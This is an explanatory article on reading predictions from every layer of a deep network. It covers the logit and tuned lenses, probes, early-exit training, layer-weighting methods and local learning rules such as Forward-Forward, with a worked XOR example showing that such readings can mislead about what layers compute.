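# Predictions read from every layer of a deep network, and what they explain

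## What a prediction at every depth is

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into an answer through a long series of steps called layers. The answer normally comes out after the last layer. But each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and researchers can also turn any of those lists into a provisional answer. Some networks are designed with an output at every layer. In other cases, researchers attach outputs to the earlier layers of a finished network. Either way, the result is a sequence of predictions, one per layer, ending with the final answer.

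Researchers often offer this sequence as an explanation of how the answer forms, and its appeal is that it is short enough to read. In their survey *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues point out that a list of all a network's operations and parameters would explain it completely. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that list includes about ten billion operations for a single picture. The same network has only about a hundred layers, and a person can read a hundred predictions, especially when each one is in the vocabulary of the answer ("cat", "lorry"). *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) even presents the label predictions at a network's hidden layers as "layer explanations". It is harder to tell whether such a sequence is also a true account of what the layers compute, because that depends on where the predictions come from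 and what one takes them to mean.

### Layers and hidden states

*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook on AI, defines a network as a chain of functions, f(x) = f_n(…f_2(f_1(x))). Each function is a layer, which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and returns another. The number of layers is the network's depth. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without nonlinear functions between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

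The vector that a network holds after layer l is its hidden state, written h_l. The encoded input is h_0 and the last state is h_L. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the earlier layers are called "hidden" because training examples specify only what the output layer should produce for each input. Training adjusts all the weights in whatever way improves the final output. Ordinary training therefore doesn't require an intermediate layer to hold a prediction, so finding one there is a discovery about the network.

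Most of the networks in which researchers look for such predictions have residual connections, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* made standard in image classifiers in 2015. A layer with a residual connection adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(h_(l-1))

Here F_l is whatever layer l computes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied this rule repeatedly and found that any later state equals any earlier state plus everything the layers in between have added:

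h_L = h_l + F_(l+1)(h_l) + … + F_L(h_(L-1))

In a plain network, by contrast, each layer overwrites the vector, and the final state is closer to a long product of matrices than to a sum. The running sum is the residual stream. All layers read from it and write to it, and the vector keeps the same number of coordinates throughout. This is what makes it possible even to try the network's last step on an early state. (The formula is not exact everywhere. As He and colleagues note, a few layers in image networks change the size of the vector, and there the sum breaks.)

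Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate residual stream for each token. At each position, a layer can also use the states at earlier positions. The model predicts the next token at every position, so a per-layer reading of a language model is usually a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other.

### From a hidden state to probabilities

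To get an answer from a hidden state, a network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A logit can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out. With two possible answers, and logits of 0 and s, the probability of the second is 1/(1 + e^(-s)).

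Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and for classifiers this is usually cross-entropy. For a single example, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. If the right answer in the example above is the one with probability 0.67, the loss is 0.41; if it is the one with 0.09, the loss is 2.41. If the network assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers, the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the slope of this loss with respect to each logit, which is the predicted probability minus the true value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest).

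A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p. It is the sum over all answers of p log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two sets agree. When p puts all its weight on the correct label, KL divergence and cross-entropy are equal. But p can also be the network's own final prediction. KL divergence then measures how far a layer's prediction is from the network's final one, which may be wrong, whereas cross-entropy against the label measures how far it is from the correct answer.

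### The definition, and where the head comes from

With these pieces, the per-layer prediction at layer l is

p_l = softmax(g_l(h_l))

where g_l is a function that turns the hidden state into logits. Together with the softmax it makes up the head of that layer. The formula looks the same for every method, and that hides a good deal, since the head can come from three places.

Designers can build a network to make a prediction at every depth. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) describes a scheme in which they attach an auxiliary classifier to each hidden layer and train all the classifiers along with the network, by adding their losses to the loss at the final layer. The training signal from each classifier flows back into the weights of the layers beneath it, so predictions read from such a network show what its layers hold after training has pushed each of them towards the label.

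The head can also be the network's own final head, applied unchanged to an earlier layer. In language models this is called the logit lens, and it needs no further training. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, applying the final head to h_l is the same as running the rest of the network with every later update set to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

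One can also fit a head after training, keeping the network's weights fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave each layer a head of the form softmax(W h + b) and trained only W and b, using cross-entropy on the true labels. They compared these heads to thermometers, which take readings in many places without altering what they measure. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues instead fits a map from each layer to the final head, training it to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own final prediction. One reason for using the model's prediction as the target is that training on true labels rewards a head for learning things the model itself never learned.

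### Three questions

People put three different questions to a per-layer prediction, often without saying which one they have in mind.

What one can read from a layer depends on both the hidden state and the class of heads used to read it. An answer is decodable at layer l if some head in that class recovers it from h_l. In the sense of information theory, the input already contains everything that any later layer does. Alain and Bengio invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem that no step of processing can add information about the original input. The layers change how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger only from the picture. A claim that something is decodable must therefore specify the kind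 of head.

A prediction read from a layer can be understood as what the network would answer if it stopped there. With built-in heads this is literally true, since one can stop the computation and use the output. The logit lens, which is used on networks that have only a final head, is usually explained the same way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the lens shows what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it to beginners as the choice the model would make if it had to commit to a prediction right away. But an ordinary network never has to commit early, and training has not prepared it to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that the final head needs its input in a certain format, which an intermediate state may not have. Belrose and colleagues object that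 treating the missing updates as zero is somewhat arbitrary, because later layers might add roughly the same vector on every input, and the final head may have come to depend on it. A fitted head's prediction is even further from being the network's own answer, since that head is not part of the network.

Even so, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the unmodified head over a fitted one because they wanted to know how close each state is to one that the model's head can decode directly into the answer. A fitted head would have obscured this by compensating for the missing layers.

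The question *What did this layer do?* is about the computation F_l and its effect on the output. Gilpin and colleagues make a similar distinction between explanations of representation, which concern what information a network holds, and explanations of processing, which concern why a given input leads to a given output. A jump in accuracy between two neighbouring layers is a difference between two readings of representation, though it can look like evidence about processing.

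Evidence about processing requires a causal test, in which researchers change, remove or swap part of a hidden state, run the rest of the network, and see what happens to the output. Lincroft and colleagues ran such a test on a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They took the hidden state at layer 20 over the word "Tower" in a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower and copied it into the Colosseum sentence at the same layer. The model's answer changed to "Paris". The logit lens, applied to that same state, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so the top-ranked word was a poor guide to the state's effect on the output.

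Curth and colleagues use both kinds of evidence on short family puzzles, where the model must work out, for example, that the sister of Michael's son is Michael's daughter. The logit lens shows at which layer the right relation becomes readable at the last word. For the causal test, they change one relation in the story so that the model's answer changes, then restore a single hidden state from the original run. A recovery score measures how much of the original answer comes back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Repeating the test across layers and words shows where the model holds the information about that relation and at which layer it reaches the end of the sentence.

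### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the three questions can have different answers. Its task is exclusive or (XOR): given two bits a and b, answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weights below are chosen for clarity. Training would be unlikely to find weights this simple, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* says the same of its own hand-made solution to XOR.

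The residual stream has four coordinates and starts as h_0 = (a, b, 0, 0). Layer 1 computes the product ab as ReLU(a + b - 1), which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and writes it into the third coordinate. Layer 2 computes s = 8(a + b - 2ab - 0.5) and writes it into the fourth. The final head uses only the fourth coordinate and gives the answer 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(-s)).

| a, b | ab, from layer 1 | s, from layer 2 | Final probability of 1 | With layer 1 removed | With layer 2 removed |
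|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | -4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | -4 | 0.02 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |

Suppose an investigator reads every layer through the final head. The fourth coordinate is 0 both at the input and after layer 1, so at both points the head gives a probability of 0.5 for all four cases. After layer 2 the probabilities are 0.98 or 0.02, always on the correct side of 0.5. The average cross-entropy is 0.693 at the input, 0.693 after layer 1, and 0.018 after layer 2. On this evidence, layer 1 contributes nothing to the prediction and layer 2 does all the computation.

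A second investigator fits a new logistic head, softmax(W h + b), to each layer. On the input, the best such head also gives 0.5 everywhere, for a loss of 0.693. The slope formula from *Dive into Deep Learning* confirms this. At 0.5, the errors are +0.5 on the two cases whose answer is 0 and -0.5 on the two whose answer is 1, and their contributions to the slope cancel for each weight. Because the fitting problem is convex, no other head does better. The input contains all the information needed, as the data processing inequality requires, but no linear head can extract it. After layer 1, a head with weights of 8 on a, 8 on b and -16 on ab, and a constant of -4, reproduces the network's final probabilities exactly, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Layer 1 now seems to have solved the task, with nothing left for layer 2 to do.

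The second investigator would reach the same wrong conclusion after training the fitted head to match the network's final prediction instead of the label. The KL divergence would fall from 0.60 on the input to zero after layer 1.

Both investigators measured correctly. A linear head can decode the answer after layer 1, and the network's own head would output 0.5 if the computation stopped there. Their mistake is to infer from either fact what the layers did. The last two columns of the table show what happens when a layer is removed. Without layer 1, the third coordinate stays at 0 and the network computes ordinary OR, which is wrong on (1, 1). Without layer 2, it outputs 0.5 for every input. Both layers are therefore necessary, but neither sequence of predictions shows this.

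Replacing one coordinate shows how the two layers depend on each other. For the input (1, 0), the network gives 1 a probability of 0.98. If we replace the third coordinate with its value for the input (1, 1), layer 2 computes s = 8(1 - 2 - 0.5) = -12, and the probability drops to about six in a million. The final head ignores the third coordinate, so the replacement changes the answer through layer 2.

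Even these tests do not settle which layer matters more, because the answer depends on the measure. Layer 2 matters more by accuracy, since removing layer 1 leaves three of the four answers correct, while removing layer 2 reduces the network to chance. Layer 1 matters more by cross-entropy. Without it, the network assigns almost all the probability to a wrong answer on (1, 1), and the average loss rises to 3.01, compared with 0.693 without layer 2.

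## Networks trained with an output at every layer

When a network has built-in heads, on all its layers or only on some, training has to serve every one of them at once. It does so by minimising a weighted sum of their losses, the joint objective:

J = a_1 C_1 + a_2 C_2 + … + a_L C_L

C_l is the cross-entropy between the prediction at layer l and the correct label, averaged over the training examples, and a_l is a weight that the designer chooses. Setting every weight except a_L to zero gives ordinary training. In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026), Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues give the final head a weight of 1 and all the earlier heads the same weight γ, which is at most 1. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), each head's weight is proportional to its depth, so with twelve layers the last head has about 15% of the total weight and the first about 1%.

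### What the extra losses do to the early layers

In a twelve-layer network, the fifth layer receives gradients (the slopes that training follows) from heads 5 to 12, whereas in ordinary training it would receive one only from head 12. The first layer has to suit all twelve heads, which can be difficult because, as *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) points out, the gradients from different heads may conflict. Training then tends to shape the early layers mainly as inputs for the deeper heads, and the early heads remain under-trained.

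Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, measured these effects by training the same networks in three ways. Joint training uses the objective above from the start. Disjoint training first trains the network with only its final head, then freezes its weights and fits the other heads. Mixed training begins like ordinary training and then switches to the joint objective. A disjointly trained head is what the previous section called a fitted head, so comparing disjoint with joint training shows how far the extra gradients alter the layers themselves. In one comparison, using a small image model on ImageNet limited to an average of a quarter of the full computation, the network with fitted heads classified 10.2% of test images correctly, while the jointly trained network classified 36.4% correctly.

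Kubaty and colleagues also found that when the heads could influence the network's weights, the hidden states at every depth varied along more independent directions. Early layers kept more information about the input than in an ordinary network, and the last layers kept less. They then tracked the loss while moving gradually from the weights of one trained network to those of another. The loss stayed low between the disjoint and mixed networks, but the path to the jointly trained network crossed a region of high loss, which suggests that joint training had found a different kind of solution. Findings from the built-in heads of a jointly trained network may therefore not hold for a network with the same architecture and data that was trained only at its output.

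### From training aid to early exit

These heads were originally meant to aid training or save computation, not to explain the network. The deeply supervised nets of Lee and colleagues (2015) used extra losses to bring a training signal directly to the early layers. BranchyNet (Teerapittayanon and colleagues, 2016) saved computation through early exit, in which the network stops at an early head and gives that head's answer if the head is confident enough. Multi-scale dense networks followed in 2017, with connections between features at different depths and image scales. Shallow-deep networks (2019) used their intermediate heads partly to prevent "overthinking", in which later layers waste computation on an answer that is already correct, or even make it wrong.

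The usual exit rule compares a head's highest probability, or the spread of its probabilities, with a threshold. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes other rules, such as stopping when successive heads agree or pooling the predictions of several heads.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) at Meta applied the idea to large language models. All layers share the model's own output head, and the training loss includes the head's predictions from intermediate layers. During training they also skip layers at random, and they skip later layers more often so that the model relies less on them. During generation, the early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers check all of them at once and correct them where necessary. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast.

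This training also made predictions read from the middle of the model far better. The usual measure for language models is perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token (lower is better). At layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 1,900 to 8.1 with the training. At the last layer, it was 4.3 both before and after.

Without such training, early exit has become less useful for recent language models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models. They made early exit unrealistically easy by letting the exit rule compare each layer's logits with the final ones, which a real system would not yet have. They allowed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to fall by at most about five points. Llama 2 7B could then skip 4.7% of its layers on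 average, but Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.2% and Qwen3 8B 0.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, was an exception at 7.3%. Wei and colleagues also found that the middle layers of an older model, Pythia 12B, grew less similar to the final layer during training. Current models will probably have to be trained to give usable early answers.

### The case for built-in heads as an explanation

Because the heads are part of the network, their predictions seem to explain it better than readings through a head that someone attached later. The argument goes like this:

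1. Training taught the network to answer at this layer, so the prediction there is the network's own answer.
2. All the heads choose among the same labels, so their answers are comparable.
3. The change from one layer's answer to the next is therefore what the later layer contributed.

How much a layer is trained to make predictions depends on the weight of its loss in the training objective. In LayerSkip, these weights grow roughly with the square of the depth. For its 32-layer Llama 2 model, with every exit switched on, the formula gives the sixteenth layer about 2% of the total weight and the last layer 11%. The first layer has a weight of zero, so it isn't directly trained to make predictions.

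A larger weight makes the early predictions better, but it also makes them less of a discovery. Püttschneider and colleagues prove this in a precise form for residual networks. They assume that some infinitely deep network could bring the training loss at layer k below βρ^k, for a constant β and a ρ smaller than 1. A trained network that comes within δ of the lowest possible joint objective then has an objective of at most

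J_max = γβ/(1 - ρ) + β + δ

however many layers it has. Each head whose loss is above some level ε adds at least γε to the objective, so there can be no more than J_max/(γε) such heads. Suppose, for illustration, that β = 2.3 (about the loss from guessing among ten classes), ρ = 0.8, δ = 0 and γ = 1. At most 27 heads can then have a loss above 0.5, whether the network has 50 layers or 500. With γ = 0.1, the limit is 69.

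Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agree with this. Networks with 18, 36 and 54 residual blocks all reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 30 blocks. When they varied γ in the deepest network, the number of heads with a high loss hardly changed for values above 0.2 but grew sharply as γ approached zero. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures, can thus reach its final predictions early or late depending on the designer's choice of γ. If one trained network recognises a lorry by block 20, that is only weak evidence that recognising a lorry takes 20 blocks.

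The heads' predictions have the same form because they share a set of labels, but agreement between two heads is not always independent evidence. The survey of early exit in NLP describes methods that train the intermediate heads to copy the final one, a technique called distillation, so any agreement between them is partly a result of that training.

### Does the difference between two answers belong to the layer?

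The inference to what a layer contributed can be checked with a little algebra. Suppose each layer has its own linear head, so that the logits at layer l are W_l h_l + b_l. In a residual network, where layer l+1 adds F_(l+1)(h_l) to the state, the logits change between the two layers by

W_(l+1) F_(l+1)(h_l) + (W_(l+1) - W_l) h_l + (b_(l+1) - b_l)

Only the first term involves anything that layer l+1 computed. The others come from the change of heads, and they can be large even when the layer leaves the state unchanged. For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the state is a single number, h = 1. If the first head gives one answer a score of 0.5h and the next head gives it 3h, that answer's probability rises from 0.62 to 0.95 even if the layer between them adds zero. Someone looking only at the predictions would wrongly attribute the increase to the layer.

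Many early-exit networks also use more than a linear map in the head. Elhoushi and colleagues mention designs with whole modules at each exit. Such a module can perform computations that the main network performs elsewhere or not at all.

A further difficulty arises when the head sits on a side branch, meaning that no later part of the network uses its output. The head affects the final answer during training, through its gradients, but has no effect afterwards. Swapping the "cat" and "lorry" labels in a trained network's intermediate head would change that head's predictions but not the final answer for any picture.

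The part of the hidden state that the branch reads may have no effect on the final answer. Suppose a state has two coordinates, u and v, and the branch reads only u while the later layers use only v. If a layer raises u from 1 to 3, the branch's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95, but the final answer does not change. Joint training could produce a similar division, because it rewards a layer for keeping information that helps its own branch, whether or not later layers need it. The extra independent directions that Kubaty and colleagues found are compatible with this, though their measurement cannot show which outputs use which directions. Testing it would require changing the part of the state that the branch reads and checking whether the final output changes.

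### Passing the prediction on

Some designs avoid the side branch. In the networks of Püttschneider and colleagues, an intermediate state travels along the remaining skip connections to the final head, bypassing all the later residual blocks. The path is the one the state would take anyway, and the head is the one that gives the final answer. Where the skip connections simply copy the state and the head is linear, the final logits are

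W h_L + b = (W h_l + b) + W F_(l+1)(h_l) + … + W F_L(h_(L-1))

The prediction at layer l is then part of the final prediction, and each later block adds a definite amount to it. This is the logit lens applied to a network that was trained to make those early predictions. LayerSkip's shared head works in much the same way, except that language models normalise the state before the head, so the amounts do not add up exactly.

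In this design, where the layers share an output head, the change in logits from one layer to the next measures the later layer's direct contribution to the answer. It does not include what that layer wrote for other layers to use. For example, the first layer of the XOR network in the previous section adds nothing to the logits, but without it the network gets one case in four wrong. Logits are more suitable than probabilities here, because the same addition to a logit changes a probability of 0.5 much more than one of 0.99.

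*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes another way to pass predictions on. Each exit has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each input, and the gate mixes the exit's own prediction with the output of the next exit. With three exits, the result is

y = g_1 y_1 + (1 - g_1)[g_2 y_2 + (1 - g_2) y_3]

If the gates are 0.3 and 0.5, the three predictions have shares of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. If the predictions give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the final probability is 0.27 + 0.07 + 0.14 = 0.48. The three terms in this sum are the exact contributions of the three exits.

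The method trains only on the loss of the final output. This weakens the claim that training taught each layer to answer, because an exit's errors don't raise the loss if another exit regularly corrects them. Side branches have the opposite problem, since each prediction is trained to be right but none is used in the final answer. A designer could combine the gates with a loss at each exit, but this would bring back the conflict between gradients.

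### Weighting the layers: LAYA

*LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) also uses every layer to produce the answer, but combines hidden states instead of predictions. A small adapter converts each layer's state into a vector z_i of a common size. A scoring network then takes all these vectors as input and assigns each layer a weight α_i. The weights add up to 1 and differ from one input to the next. The head classifies the weighted sum α_1 z_1 + … + α_L z_L, and the whole system trains on a single loss at the output. Vessio presents the weights as an explanation of each answer, showing how much each layer mattered.

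He tested LAYA on three image tasks. He used simple three-layer networks for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and a pretrained twelve-block transformer with frozen weights for sorting paintings by style. The comparison included an ordinary head on the last layer, a head that reads all the layers side by side, and ScalarMix, which learns one fixed set of layer weights for all inputs.

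To test how well the weights explain the network's answers, he masked one layer's state at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. "Faithfulness" in the table is the average rank correlation between a method's layer scores and these drops, where 1 means that both rank the layers in the same order. The gradient methods estimate each layer's importance from the slope of the output.

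| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, last layer only | 88.3% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy, LAYA | 88.3% | 72.1% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy, best other combination of layers | 88.1% | 71.6% | 81.7% |
| Faithfulness, LAYA's weights | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Faithfulness, ScalarMix's fixed weights | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness, better of two gradient methods | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

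The accuracy differences on the first two tasks are within the variation between training runs. On the paintings, using the earlier layers helped a great deal, but simpler ways of combining them helped slightly more than LAYA. LAYA's weights match the effect of masking well on the small networks, which have only three layers to rank, and much less well on the network with twelve blocks. The weights were better at identifying a single important layer. On the paintings, removing the block with the largest weight lowered confidence in the answer by 0.58 on average, about as much as removing the block ranked highest by the best gradient method.

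These tests measure only how the output head uses the layers. On CIFAR-10, masking a randomly chosen layer lowered confidence by 0.23 on average, and masking the most important one lowered it by 0.67, roughly as expected if only the last of the three layers mattered. But the last layer is computed from the first two, so the mask seems to have hidden each state only from the output head, while later layers could still use it. The network may therefore still need the first layer even if that layer's weight is near zero.

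A layer's weight also differs from a prediction because it does not indicate which label the layer's own output would favour, or whether that label matches the final answer. A layer can have a weight of 0.6 for both an image of a cat and an image of a lorry. The layer's contribution to the result depends on its vector as well as its weight. If two layers have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their vectors on their own would give "cat" logits of 0.2 and 9, the first layer contributes 0.18 to the result and the second contributes 0.9.

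A prediction could still be read from each layer of LAYA. Because the head is linear up to its softmax, the final logits equal the weighted average of the logits it would give to each z_i separately. These separate logits would show what each layer predicts, in addition to how much weight it gets. But like the gated exits, they have no loss of their own, so nothing in the training makes any one of them a good prediction.

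### What readability costs

Adding heads to a network can lower the accuracy of its final answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Early Exits in Multi-Exit Architectures via Curriculum Learning* (2021) describes the weights in the joint objective as a trade-off between the early exits and the final layer, and adds that the number and positions of the exits also matter. Püttschneider and colleagues got slightly better test accuracy with a head at every sixth block than with one at every block.

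Kubaty and colleagues give the most direct measurements, reporting test accuracy when the network may use its full computational budget. The column for heads fitted after training is the baseline, because this method leaves the original network unchanged.

| Network and dataset | Heads fitted afterwards | Joint training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
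| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 65.7% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 71.6% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 78.4% | 76.4% | 78.3% |

Joint training lowered scores on ImageNet, the largest dataset, by two to three points, but raised them on CIFAR-100. Mixed training removed nearly all of the drop on ImageNet. For image classifiers of this size, then, built-in heads lower scores very little if the network first learns the task without them.

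The evidence for language models is less clear. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the loss at all layers in every training step lowered the last layer's accuracy, so they switched the exits on in rotation or one after another. Even so, the last layer's MMLU score fell from 46.0% to 43.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 66.5% to 60.5% for Llama 3 8B. Unlike the originals, both models had also received further training on new text, so the exits may not account for the whole drop. They also trained smaller versions from scratch, with and without the method, on the same amount of text. With the method, the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others.

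In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to make a language model readable by changing the units inside each layer, without requiring predictions from its layers. In the attention part, which moves information between tokens, he used a function to keep the values between 0 and 1 so that each can act as a feature detector. In the rest of the layer, he replaced the usual units with explicit logical operations such as "A and B" and "A but not B".

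Between 44% and 62% of the attention values became selective detectors. The models scored about the same as a conventional one on standard tests, though one design had noticeably worse perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When one of the models completed "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", Oskin could trace the word to a unit that combines a detector for superlatives with one for negation. The models have only 125 million parameters, and he trained each design once.

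In an earlier version, which came closer to a prediction at every layer, Oskin tied what each attention unit writes to the model's vocabulary so that its output would always decode into words. The units stopped responding to the input and wrote a constant that reproduced the overall frequency of each word. This is an easy way to lower the loss, but it makes the readable output uninformative about the sentence. Restricting only what the units detect, and not what they write, solved the problem.

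A second paper, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), reports two attempts to make every layer readable in the coordinates of the output. A conventional language model changes its coordinates from layer to layer, much as if each layer rotated the space. Oskin first added a loss that pulled each layer's prediction towards the final one. The angle between the layers' coordinates shrank to about 14 degrees but no lower. At the strongest setting, performance on LAMBADA fell by up to 48%, and the only setting that did not reduce performance left the coordinates almost unchanged.

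He then built the alignment into the architecture by adding a learned rotation after every block, meant to cancel the block's own rotation. Perplexity rose about tenfold, or 2.3 nats of cross-entropy per token, and the rotation he was trying to remove increased. Because the attempt failed, the rise in perplexity does not measure how much performance a model with fully aligned layers would lose.

Oskin concludes that the changing coordinates are part of how the model computes, since early layers cannot both decode to the output and do their part of the computation. LayerSkip shows that this conflict can be less severe, because it made the middle layers of much larger models readable with a drop of a few points in accuracy. But its training objective was also less demanding. It trains early layers to predict the next word as well as they can, with a loss that has little weight at those layers,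 whereas Oskin's added loss pushed every layer towards a prediction that the full model needs all its layers to reach.

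## Networks in which each layer learns the label by itself

In a jointly trained network, an early layer learns from its own head and from every head above it. In local learning, each layer has its own objective and receives no error from later layers. Researchers developed the idea mainly for reasons unrelated to explanation. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends errors back through the whole network, which seems biologically implausible and uses a lot of memory.

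If every layer's objective involves the label, every layer has to carry information about it. Local learning also makes the per-layer predictions unusually easy to interpret, because later layers have no influence on earlier ones. The first five layers of an eleven-layer network turn out just as they would in a five-layer network with the same starting weights and data, so the prediction at layer 5 is that of a complete, smaller network. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) similarly describes the best-known local method as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each instead of one deep network.

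### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward method in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes of ordinary training with two forward passes. The network receives each training image once with its correct label (a positive example) and once with a wrong one (a negative example). The label is part of the image. With ten classes, the first ten pixels are black except for one white pixel, whose position indicates the class.

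Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025) set out the objective in *Mono-Forward*. A layer's goodness G is the sum of the squares of its activations. With a threshold θ, the loss is log(1 + e^(θ - G)) on a positive example and log(1 + e^(G - θ)) on a negative one. Training pushes the goodness above θ when the image and label match, and below it when they don't. For example, activations of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give a goodness of 3.5. If θ is 2, the loss is 0.20 if the label is correct and 1.70 if it is wrong. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that each layer learns to ignore features that do not correlate with the label, because the positive and negative versions of an image differ only in the label.

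To classify a new image, the network tries every label in turn, adds up the goodness of all the layers for each one, and picks the label with the highest total. A single layer's prediction is the label that gives the highest goodness in that layer.

Each layer divides its activations by their length before passing them on, so that the next layer can't just copy the goodness it received. But this removes the quantity that the layer learned to control. *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes this as a dilemma, because the objective doesn't constrain the pattern that remains. If accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the second layer has computed its own score from that pattern rather than improved on the first layer's score.

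Forward-Forward is also less accurate than backpropagation, and much of the gap comes from its objective. Gong and colleagues tested whether local learning was the cause, using a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. It scored 48.6% with Forward-Forward and 58.4% with backpropagation. When they kept the goodness objective but propagated errors through the whole network, the score rose only to 50.1%. Comparing the correct label with all nine wrong ones together, instead of one at a time, raised it to 53.3%.

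Mono-Forward gives each layer a linear head and trains the layer and head together with cross-entropy, without sending any gradient to the layer below. A network with three larger hidden layers trained this way scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9% for backpropagation.

### Forward Projection

Robert O'Shea and Bipin Rajendran train networks without gradient descent in *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*. They first choose a target value for each hidden unit on each training example, then solve for the weights that come closest to producing those values.

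Let h_(l-1) be the vector that enters layer l, and let y be the label, written as a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Before training, the method draws two matrices of random numbers, Q_l and U_l, which never change. The target values for the layer are

t_l = sign(h_(l-1) Q_l) + sign(y U_l)

where the sign function turns positive numbers into +1 and negative ones into -1. Each class thus has a random code of +1s and -1s across the layer's units. Each input has a code too, and the target is the sum of the two. Without the input's code, all examples of a class would have the same target, and many of the units would be redundant.

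The layer computes z_l = h_(l-1) W_l and then applies its nonlinear function. To find W_l, the method uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared distance between z_l and the targets, plus a penalty λ on large weights. This has an exact solution:

W_l = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀT

The rows of A are the layer's inputs for all the training examples, the rows of T are the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The method solves this once per layer, freezing each layer before moving on to the next. On Fashion-MNIST, training took 0.34 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for backpropagation.

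For a new input, the label is unknown, but the input's code is easy to compute. Subtracting it from z_l leaves an estimate of the class code, which the method converts into a prediction:

ŷ_l = tanh(z_l - sign(h_(l-1) Q_l)) U_l⁺

Here U_l⁺, the pseudo-inverse of U_l, translates class codes back into labels. The sign function has no inverse, so tanh, which squeezes numbers to between -1 and 1, takes the place of an inverse. Suppose one unit has a code of +1 for the input, +1 for "heart attack" and -1 for "normal". Its target is then 2 for a heart attack and 0 for a normal recording. If its actual value is 1.6, subtracting the input's code leaves 0.6, which favours "heart attack". The prediction combines this evidence from all the units.

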